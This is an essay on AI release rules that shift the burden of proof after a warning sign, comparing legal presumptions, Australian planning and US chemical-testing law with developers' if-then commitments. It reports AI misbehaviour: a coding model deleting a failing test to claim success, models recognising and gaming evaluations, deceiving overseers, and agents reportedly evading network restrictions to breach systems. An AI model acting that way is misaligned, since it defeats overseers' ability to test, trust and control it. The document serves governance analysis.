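# Rules that presume an AI model releasable until a warning sign appears

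## How a warning sign can shift the burden of proof

Companies normally test an AI model and use the results to decide whether to release it. Under a burden-shifting release rule, the developer may release the model by default. If a defined warning sign appears, the developer must show that the model is acceptable before releasing it or, if it is already out, to keep it in service. Many AI companies have adopted a version of this rule in their if-then commitments, which are advance promises to apply stated protections or halt if a stated capability or risk appears.

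The warning sign may concern a model's capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It may concern the model's safeguards, which are the measures inside or around it that prevent misuse or unauthorised action. For example, a tester might find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses these measures. Or it may concern misalignment, which means that the model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. A coding model that deletes a failing test in order to report success is misaligned in a small way. A model that behaves well only while it is being observed is a harder problem, because its misalignment also makes the evidence about it unreliable.

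### The parts of the rule

A rule of this kind has five parts:

- the presumption of release, which is the default that a developer may release a model unless a defined warning sign appears;
- the trigger, which is the finding or event that ends the presumption;
- the judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred and, usually, whether the developer has answered it;
- the standard for clearance, which is what the developer must show after a trigger;
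- the model's status while the question is open: withheld, restricted to some users, or still on general release.

Who decides whether a warning sign has appeared can matter more than how the rule defines the sign, though drafters tend to focus on the definition. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. In its account, AI companies both build and decide, while independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. If only the developer can declare that a warning sign has appeared, the rule is a weak constraint on a developer with a launch date, who has a reason not to declare it.

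Whether a model stays on sale during the inquiry determines who gains from delay. A developer with a weak case benefits from a slow inquiry if sales continue, but if the model has to wait, a critic with a weak finding can delay the developer by months. Stock exchanges halt trading at a price level fixed in advance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this way nobody has to decide on a stop in the middle of a panic. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, withdrawing the original does little because other people hold copies.

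Two simpler rules never shift the burden of proof. Under the first, the developer must prove safety whether or not anything has gone wrong. US nuclear regulation works this way, requiring a reactor's designers to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites this precedent in arguing for a permanent burden on AI developers. Under the second, objectors must always prove danger, and a model is released if testers find no fault in it. But Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams, the groups that attack a model to find its flaws, often overlook bugs, particularly when they have little access or money.

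Under the burden-shifting rule, developers don't have to defend most models in full, and objectors don't have to prove a danger that they may only partly understand. The rule also has a gap that neither of the simpler rules has in quite this form, which is that a developer that tests little will seldom find a warning sign. The presumption of release is therefore worth having only if developers are also required to look for warning signs.

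### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

Lawyers distinguish two duties within the "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, and the party bearing it loses if doubt remains. A warning sign can shift either one. If a rule provides only that "the burden" shifts, it is unclear whether this includes the burden of persuasion, which is the more important of the two.

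In US federal civil cases, a party facing a presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start (Justia, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*). North Dakota deliberately went further by requiring the party facing the presumption to prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true (North Dakota Courts, *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally*, 2014).

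The two approaches give different results when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the weaker one, which the official note to the North Dakota rule describes as a "bursting bubble", the presumption disappears once the opposing party has brought enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour. The party with the original burden of proof then loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under North Dakota's rule, the party with the presumption on its side wins in that situation.

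Suppose a test suggests that a model deceives its overseers. The developer replies that a badly worded prompt caused the behaviour, and the judge finds the two explanations equally plausible. If the warning sign shifted only the burden of production, the developer met it by offering a credible explanation. The objector must still prove the danger and cannot, so the model is released. If the warning sign shifted the burden of persuasion, the developer has not met it, and the model is not released.

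Shifting only the burden of production raises the worry that a developer can always come up with some explanation. The US Supreme Court addressed this worry in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a sex-discrimination case. It held that once an employee has made out an initial case, the employer has only to produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision and "need not persuade the court" that the reason was the real one. The appeals court had required more because it feared that employers would invent respectable reasons. Justice Powell, writing for a unanimous court, thought the employee already had enough protection. The employer's explanation has to be clear and reasonably specific, so that the employee can challenge it. The employer still has an incentive to be convincing, and the employee can get evidence through pre-trial disclosure and from the files of the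 federal agency that investigates such complaints.

Outside critics of an AI model usually lack access to the evidence its developer holds. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this remains undisclosed. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) describes the same imbalance in copyright suits and concludes that the developer should bear the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production, since only the developer has the records of what went into its model. The paper cites US patent law as precedent. There, once a patent holder makes a threshold showing that a manufacturer used its patented process, the manufacturer must prove that it used a different one.

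That reasoning applies fairly well to release decisions. It is strongest for misalignment, where the key evidence may be in training records and internal logs. It is weaker for a jailbreak that anyone with an account can try, where shifting only the burden of production might be enough. Shifting the burden of persuasion also means that a mistaken finding will hold back a harmless model if nobody can conclusively disprove it.

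### What can count as a trigger

A test score is the clearest trigger because people can dispute whether the test measures the right thing, but not what the score was. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger protections, and a score at or above it ends the presumption that the model can be released. Some developers also set a lower alert threshold, meant to warn them before the model reaches the capability threshold.

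A rule can treat a decline from the previous model as a warning sign, without setting an absolute threshold. If the new version lies to users more often than its predecessor, that alone can be the trigger. This suits misalignment, which has no agreed scale, but if a developer compares each model only with the last one, small declines can add up to a large one.

When the trigger is a failure to rule out a danger, uncertainty itself is the warning sign. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under this kind of trigger, the developer carries part of the burden of proof from the start, because it must either test well enough to rule out the danger or treat the model as though the danger were real.

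An outside tester has less stake in the launch, but testers do not always give a clear yes or no. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A rule that counts only adverse findings would ignore that refusal and still presume the model releasable. It seems better to count the refusal as a failure to rule out a problem.

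Another kind of warning sign is an incident, in which the model actually does something harmful or unauthorised. Incidents are persuasive when somebody notices them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic afterwards scanned roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three similar break-ins, and later a fourth. When the warning sign is an incident, the date on which the presumption ends therefore depends on how hard the developer is looking.

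### Refuting, fixing or containing

A developer can respond to a warning sign by refuting the finding, fixing the problem and retesting, or accepting the finding and adding safeguards. Each response requires the developer to prove something different.

The developer refutes the finding by showing that the test was faulty or that the behaviour has an innocent explanation. The model does not change, so all the earlier evidence about it still counts, including any that is unfavourable.

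Fixing a model in effect produces a new one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk-management standards call for a fresh assessment after any mitigation. This is especially important for AI models, because a developer that trains a model against the test it failed may remove the fault or may only teach the model to recognize the test. Passing the same test again is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations gained in training may make a model act more safely even when it never mentions being tested.

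A developer that accepts the finding concedes that the model could do harm and takes on the burden of showing that filters, monitoring or restricted access will prevent it. The safeguards have to withstand users if the concern is misuse, and the model itself, which may know a good deal about how they work, if the concern is misalignment.

Whichever answer it chooses, a developer can present it as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts these arguments into inability (the model cannot do the harm), control (the safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (the model could do the harm but would not) and deference (reliance on the judgment of credible AI advisers). A developer argues from inability when it refutes a capability finding and from control when it adds safeguards. To refute a misalignment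 finding, it must argue from trustworthiness, which is harder to support with tests. The public generally learns the outcome from the system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a trigger raises the probability that a model is dangerous, and how much clearance evidence has to lower it again. Of 1,000 candidate models, 5% are dangerous. The trigger fires for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

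| | Trigger fires | No trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 models that set off the trigger, 40 are dangerous, or about 30%. Of the 865 that do not, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%. A warning therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous to six times the original 5%, but most of the models that set off the trigger are safe. This is enough to justify an inquiry but far from enough to prove that a model is dangerous.

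Suppose a model can be cleared only if its chance of being dangerous is at most 2%, which means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. After the trigger, the odds of danger are 40 to 95, or 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.0204 gives about 21, so the developer needs evidence that is about 21 times likelier to appear if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A retest that safe models pass 95% of the time would be enough if dangerous models pass it no more than 4.5% of the time.

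The figure depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous candidates, and nobody knows the true share. If only 1% of candidates were dangerous, a candidate that set off the same trigger would have a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, and the evidence to clear it would need a ratio of about 4.

In this example, shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer has an effect only if the rule also sets a standard of proof well above an even chance. Under the ordinary civil standard, the developer would have to show that the model is more likely safe than not. With a 30% chance of danger, that is already true, so the developer could win without producing any evidence.

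With a retest that just meets the ratio of 21, about two of the 40 dangerous models that set off the trigger would still be released. Ten other dangerous models never set it off, so they would be released under the presumption. In this example, then, stricter clearance would not stop most of the dangerous models that reach the public.

### If the model can recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell the two apart by asking 12 of them to classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model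 tested scored highest, and newer models have since come out.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test act on that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested sometimes shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

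But if half of the dangerous models in the example recognise the first test and behave well in it, the trigger fires for only 20 dangerous models instead of 40, and 30 pass without an alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous despite setting off no trigger then rises from 1.2% to 3.4%, which is above the 2% limit that the rule sets for models under suspicion.

Recognition does more damage at the clearance stage. Suppose the chance of danger after the first test is still 30%, but half of the dangerous models recognise the retest and pass it as often as safe ones do. Dangerous models then pass about 50% of the time, the ratio of the safe models' pass rate to theirs falls from 21 to about 1.9, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 18%. Running more tests of the same kind does not help much, because a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the next. Recognition can also make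 harmless models look dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences, in which case the trigger catches more harmless models.

A judge who suspects this has to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. Wasil and colleagues suggest evidence about a model's internal workings and about how the developer trained it. They also propose a way to check the tools that read those internals. Developers would take a set of models, including some deliberately trained to deceive, and look only at cases where all the models give identical outputs. They would then see whether the tools can identify the deceptive ones. This would measure how often a tool clears an honest model and how often it clears a deceptive one, which are the two numbers needed for the arithmetic.

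## Two older laws with the same structure: Australian planning and US chemical testing

Planning authorities and chemical regulators faced suspected but unproven dangers long before AI companies did. Under Australian planning law and the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a credible suspicion of harm is enough to put a burden on the company behind the activity. In Australia, the company must then show that the danger is absent or negligible. In the US, it must pay for tests, and the government can restrict the chemical only after making a stronger finding of danger.

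### Telstra v Hornsby and the precautionary principle

The Australian rule grew out of the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. *Ecologically Sustainable Development in New South Wales* (Biscoe, 2007) gives the state's statutory wording: if serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing preventive measures. This wording leaves open who has to prove what. Justice Preston, chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, addressed that question in *Telstra Corporation v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006).

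Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put two panel antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared that the radio emissions would harm their health. Council officers recommended approval, but the council refused, and Telstra appealed. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) explains that this was a merits appeal, in which the court takes the council's place and can use all of the council's powers.

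Preston held that the burden shifts only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. The threat doesn't have to be probable, but it needs scientific support, such as a scientifically reasonable scenario or model of how the harm could occur. Preston also listed factors for judging how serious a threat is, including its geographical scale, how long the damage would last, whether anyone could manage or reverse it, and whether public concern about it has a rational basis.

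Later judges made the thresholds more definite. *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings* (Estcourt, 2014) describes how Justice Osborn applied Preston's test in *Environment East Gippsland v VicForests* (2010), a dispute over logging in old-growth forest. Osborn held that a remote risk can still be real, provided it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". For the second condition, he asked whether there was substantial uncertainty, but did not decide whether less would be enough.

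Once both conditions hold, the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real, and the developer has to show that it does not exist or is negligible. Pain and Holcombe, in *Judgments on Environmental Law in Australia*, call this a shift in the "evidential burden of proof", which lawyers usually use to mean the burden of production. The effect looks closer to a shift in the burden of persuasion, because if the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer has not shown that the threat is negligible and the decision-maker must still assume it is real. Osborn's checklist for the logging case supports this reading, since it includes whether the logging company had "demonstrated the threat is negligible".

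The shift covers only the question of environmental damage. A developer that loses on that question can still get consent, because the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage against other considerations and any precaution has to be proportionate. A later ruling on a minister's decision, summarised by the lawyers' association EPLA (2024), similarly described the principle as a rule about how to act on evidence rather than another factor to weigh. The minister in that case had faced scientific uncertainty and assumed there would be impacts. Preston also approved of adaptive management, in which a project starts small and expands as the uncertainty shrinks. A staged release of an AI model works in much the same way.

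### Why the burden did not shift to Telstra

Telstra won because the first condition was not met. Its experts and a court-appointed expert testified that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", and Preston accepted their evidence. The council relied mainly on objectors without technical expertise, who argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle whether or not the antennas met the relevant safety standards. The antennas did meet the adopted standard, according to the case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Preston found no evidence of a serious threat and granted consent with conditions.

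The residents were asking the court to treat uncertainty as a sufficient trigger. Almost any new technology would meet that test, because nobody can prove a complete absence of risk. Preston's first condition prevents this by requiring some evidence of a particular harm before uncertainty about that harm counts against the developer. By the same reasoning, pointing out that nobody fully understands how a language model works would not be enough to shift the burden to its developer. A transcript of the model deceiving a tester probably would be, even if experts disagreed about the cause.

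### What developers had to show when the principle applied

In the neighbouring state of Victoria, a planning tribunal has several times found that the principle did apply, usually because of rising sea levels. Estcourt recounts a 2009 case, *Myers v South Gippsland Shire Council*, about a proposed coastal subdivision. The tribunal lacked the information to decide, so it gave the applicant a choice between commissioning a study of the coastal hazards and being refused a permit. The applicant commissioned the study, which showed that by 2100, without protective works, the dune and the road would be gone and the site would be under seawater. Nobody in the area had a plan for dealing with this, so the tribunal refused the permit based on the applicant's own evidence.

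Adding a safeguard did not always help. In *Taip v East Gippsland Shire Council* (2010), a developer proposed to raise the floors of eight homes above the projected flood level. The tribunal agreed that the design would cope with a sea-level rise of 0.8 metres. But raising the floors would not have protected the residents, who would still have had to get in and out by roads that flooded and could have lost sewerage, water and power.

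Developers also could not get a project approved by offering to bear the risk themselves. The builders of two houses at Seaspray told the tribunal in 2009 that they knew about the flood risk and were content to live with it. The tribunal replied that planning policy required it to consider future generations too. AI developers often similarly decide to accept a risk, and most of the people it might harm have no say.

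### The US testing trigger

The Toxic Substances Control Act sets a lower threshold for requiring tests on a chemical than for restricting it. Under section 6, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can restrict a chemical if it finds that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Under section 4, the EPA must require testing if it finds that the chemical "may present" such a risk, that existing data are insufficient, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. The companies that make and process the chemical carry out the tests and share the cost.

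The main issue in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* was the meaning of "may present". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in 1988 in an opinion by Chief Judge Wald. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, or EHA, a colourless liquid that factories used to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Manufacturing consumed it completely, so none reached consumers. The EPA was worried that the roughly 400 workers who handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year might get it on their skin.

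The evidence that EHA was toxic was suggestive but poor. EHA resembles valproic acid, which harms developing embryos. In one animal study, 71.1% of the exposed group showed fetal toxicity, compared with 4.4% of the control group. But such studies used doses 10 to 30 times what the EPA thought a worker might absorb in an accident, and the agency called one of its main studies unsuitable for assessing human risk. It still ordered tests because it judged that the existing studies raised enough concern to justify better ones.

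The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court instead upheld the agency's view that it needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that workers were exposed and that EHA was toxic enough at that exposure to create an unreasonable risk. Wald reasoned largely from the structure of the Act. Even restricting a chemical under section 6 requires no more than a reasonable basis for concluding that the risk exists, so ordering a test under section 4 must require less. A congressional report on the bill had also noted that if the agency could already establish the risk, it should be regulating the chemical rather than testing it. The same report ruled out action based on "mere conjecture or speculation". The court set no numerical threshold and left the agency to judge cases between conjecture and probability.

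### How the manufacturers tried to rebut the finding

The manufacturers' best argument was that workers wore gloves. They commissioned a survey of glove use and submitted a laboratory study in which gloves soaked in EHA for seven hours let none through. They also argued that once they had cast doubt on exposure, the EPA had to produce direct evidence of it.

The court held that the agency could infer exposure from how factories made and used the chemical. The agency had to answer the industry's evidence only if that evidence showed that the chance of exposure was merely theoretical. This makes a low trigger hard to rebut, because the agency never had to show that harm was likely, and so a company must do more than show that it is unlikely.

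The manufacturers' evidence about gloves was far from sufficient. The laboratory study covered only one of the five kinds of glove that the survey found in use. The surveyors visited no factories. They questioned managers rather than workers, after telling them that their answers would be used to comment on the proposed rule. Even so, a quarter of the companies reported occasional skin contact, and 8% did not instruct their employees to wear gloves. Wald concluded that the survey supported the EPA's case. Criticizing the toxicity studies did not help the manufacturers much either, because weak studies are a reason to do more testing.

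The court also rejected the manufacturers' argument that only repeated exposure could justify a test. The EPA thought a single dose might harm a fetus, and the court accepted that rare accidents could matter when hundreds of workers might be exposed.

### How closely the court checked the agency

The court deferred to the EPA on the meaning of the statute. It asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable and did not decide whether other readings were possible. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024) but left standing the earlier decisions that had relied on it.

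The court reviewed the EPA's factual findings more strictly. The Act requires "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole, and Congress intended this to be a more searching check than agencies usually face, so Wald examined the exposure figures, the animal studies and the glove survey in detail. But the EPA needed substantial evidence only of a reason for concern. Wald quoted an earlier appeals court's description of the agency's task as demonstrating "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". A court can therefore examine a warning sign rigorously without requiring proof of the danger itself, provided the rule makes clear what the evidence has to establish.

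Congress amended the Act in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The "may present" trigger survives, but the EPA can now demand new information it needs for a formal risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It can also now require testing by issuing an order, which is quicker than making a rule.

### Comparing the two rules

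Both rules can be triggered by evidence that falls well short of showing that harm is probable, but not by speculation. An Australian developer may then lose its project if it cannot show that the threat is negligible, while a US manufacturer has to pay for some studies. The congressional report that Wald cites justified the lower bar in section 4 on the ground that a test rule burdens a company less than a restriction does. An AI release rule could similarly require the developer to investigate when there is weak evidence of misalignment and to withhold the model when the evidence is stronger.

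The US rule also partly closes the gap left by developers that do little testing. A lack of data is one of the findings that lead to a test order, so a manufacturer cannot protect itself by remaining ignorant. The EPA still needed some initial reason for concern, but evidence about a similar chemical could provide it. An AI rule might similarly require tests of a model trained in much the same way as another that had deceived its overseers.

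Neither system lets the company decide whether the trigger has been met. In New South Wales the council decides first, and a specialist court can then decide afresh and appoint its own expert. In the US a committee of government scientists recommends chemicals for testing, the EPA makes the finding and the courts review it. The US system works better for objectors without resources. The Cheltenham residents had nobody to investigate their fears and lost for lack of evidence, whereas the workers who handled EHA did not have to bring a case.

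The two laws differ most in what a company may do while the question is open. Telstra could not install its antennas until it had consent, so any delay held up its project. EHA stayed in production throughout. The government committee singled it out in May 1984, and the last test results arrived in June 1988. At the rate the EPA reported, factories would have handled another 80 to 100 million pounds of it in that time.

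The manufacturers had to run the tests while their appeal was pending because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule. They had submitted all the results before the court heard the case, and the dispute was still live mainly because exporters of EHA had to keep filing notices. ELR's *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (1987) records that a different appeals court suspended the test rule for another chemical, mesityl oxide, until the EPA had established whether its use was rising or falling. Mesityl oxide stayed on the market while the testing was on hold.

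## If-then commitments and how developers have revised them

AI companies have mostly written their own rules, in the form of if-then commitments, whereas Telstra and the makers of EHA had to follow rules made by legislatures and courts. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He saw it as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt that they will ever arrive. The first group can expect strong protections before long, and the second little more than some testing.

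### The tripwire, the protections and the tests

A developer starts by naming a tripwire, a capability that would make a model seriously dangerous. In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The imagined user has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

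The developer then promises to release a model with this capability only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice. It also promises to store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when the tripwire seems close.

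To design tests for the tripwire, Karnofsky begins with an experiment that nobody could run. It would compare how well novices succeed at making a real weapon with the model's help and with only textbooks and search engines. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism, though such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where novices most need help, and turn those steps into quick automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, and most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

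Easy tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot confirm it. A model that fails a biology quiz cannot coach a novice through making a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, warned that as models improved, easy tests would stop giving reassurance without giving a clear sign of danger. The paper proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could then settle the question, so Karnofsky suggested that the developer should arguably act on the strong possibility that the model has it.

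The *Sketch* offers six candidate tripwires, covering chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each had to carry a real chance of damage in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. All six are capabilities rather than misaligned behaviour. It lists a plan for detecting and countering "rogue" AI as a protection a developer might need once a capability has appeared. A developer that adopted only these six tripwires would not have promised to respond to a transcript of a weak model deceiving its testers.

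### A fixed response and a burden of proof

An if-then commitment specifies how a developer will respond to a finding, whereas a burden-shifting rule specifies who has to prove what. Suppose two developers both make an if-then commitment to add safeguards to any model that can help a novice build a weapon. One adds them if its testers show that the model can help, and the other adds them unless its testers show that it cannot. If the results are ambiguous, the first developer can release the model without the added safeguards and still keep its commitment, but the second cannot, because it has taken on the burden of persuasion.

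Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, combined the two. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. This meant mapping the likely threats, producing strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and testing a version without safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", as it did when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

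If a model was treated as past the threshold, it needed a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Before releasing it, Anthropic also had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it could find and fix jailbreaks quickly. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one.

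The policy also had Anthropic decide whether it had met its own burden of proof. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether each showing was good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

If a policy names a trigger but doesn't say who decides whether it has occurred, anyone can deny that it has. If the policy sets no standard for clearing the model for release, any safeguard the developer chooses will count as enough. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, lacked such a standard, because it set thresholds but let the company choose protections case by case. Having no standard can also hurt a developer that withholds a model, since it has no agreed way to show that it has done enough, and critics can keep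 asking for more.

### The Seoul commitments and the policies that followed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If a model reached one, they would continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

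This wording puts the burden on the developer, because the company has promised to stop if it cannot conclude that the remaining risk is low enough. But the company makes that assessment itself. Governments have input on the thresholds only "as appropriate", and the commitments do not give anyone outside the company the power to decide about a particular model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for some kind of accountability.

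Few of the twelve policies covered misalignment directly. Google DeepMind's listed it as a threat, and those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control. Under Anthropic's policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

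### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In version 2.2, it still promised to pause training more capable models until security was good enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest requirements are now recommendations.

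The recommendation for sabotage by a misaligned model is that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not do anything that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to publish Risk Reports describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests. It promises to keep its safeguards against weapons advice that a novice could use at least as strong as they are now.

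Anthropic previously promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, rather than with each release, in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make that judgment, but the board and the trust must also approve a report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk competitors already pose.

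Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change (Anthropic, 2026). First, the US political climate had turned against regulation. Second, one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Third, the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such trials finish.

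In 2024, Karnofsky predicted this problem with easy tests, and version 2.2 addressed it by requiring stronger safeguards when doubt remained. Anthropic acknowledges that it took this precaution with its own models, but says its internal uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation has not yet arisen. A footnote in the old policy had also covered it by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

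The old policy kept Anthropic's safeguards in place when the evidence about competitors was unclear, but the new one does not require a delay in that case. Under the footnote, the safeguards stayed in force unless Anthropic concluded that a rival had become dangerous. Version 3.0 promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Version 3.1, which followed in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, without adding a requirement to do so.

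Critics disagree about how much was lost. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought the promise in Karnofsky's 2024 paper to delay "if needed" would make little sense if it lapsed whenever other companies failed to delay. But the paper had also suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause in case a competitor was close to building a more capable model. In another LessWrong thread, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critic had argued well before the revision that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. Version 2.2 partly supports this, since interim measures would usually have let a release go ahead. But it did require Anthropic to withdraw a model if those measures fell short, and version 3.0 has no equivalent requirement.

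Others object to the whole approach. They think advocates spent years on tests and company policies when they should have pressed for direct regulation, such as liability for harm or limits on building data centres. Defenders reply that campaigns to slow AI down have achieved even less, whereas California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks.

### Changes that developers did not announce

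Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length, but the explanation left out many of the individual changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how common such omissions are. Zhu collected 43 versions of the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and whatever each had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment, tracing 710 commitments in all. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

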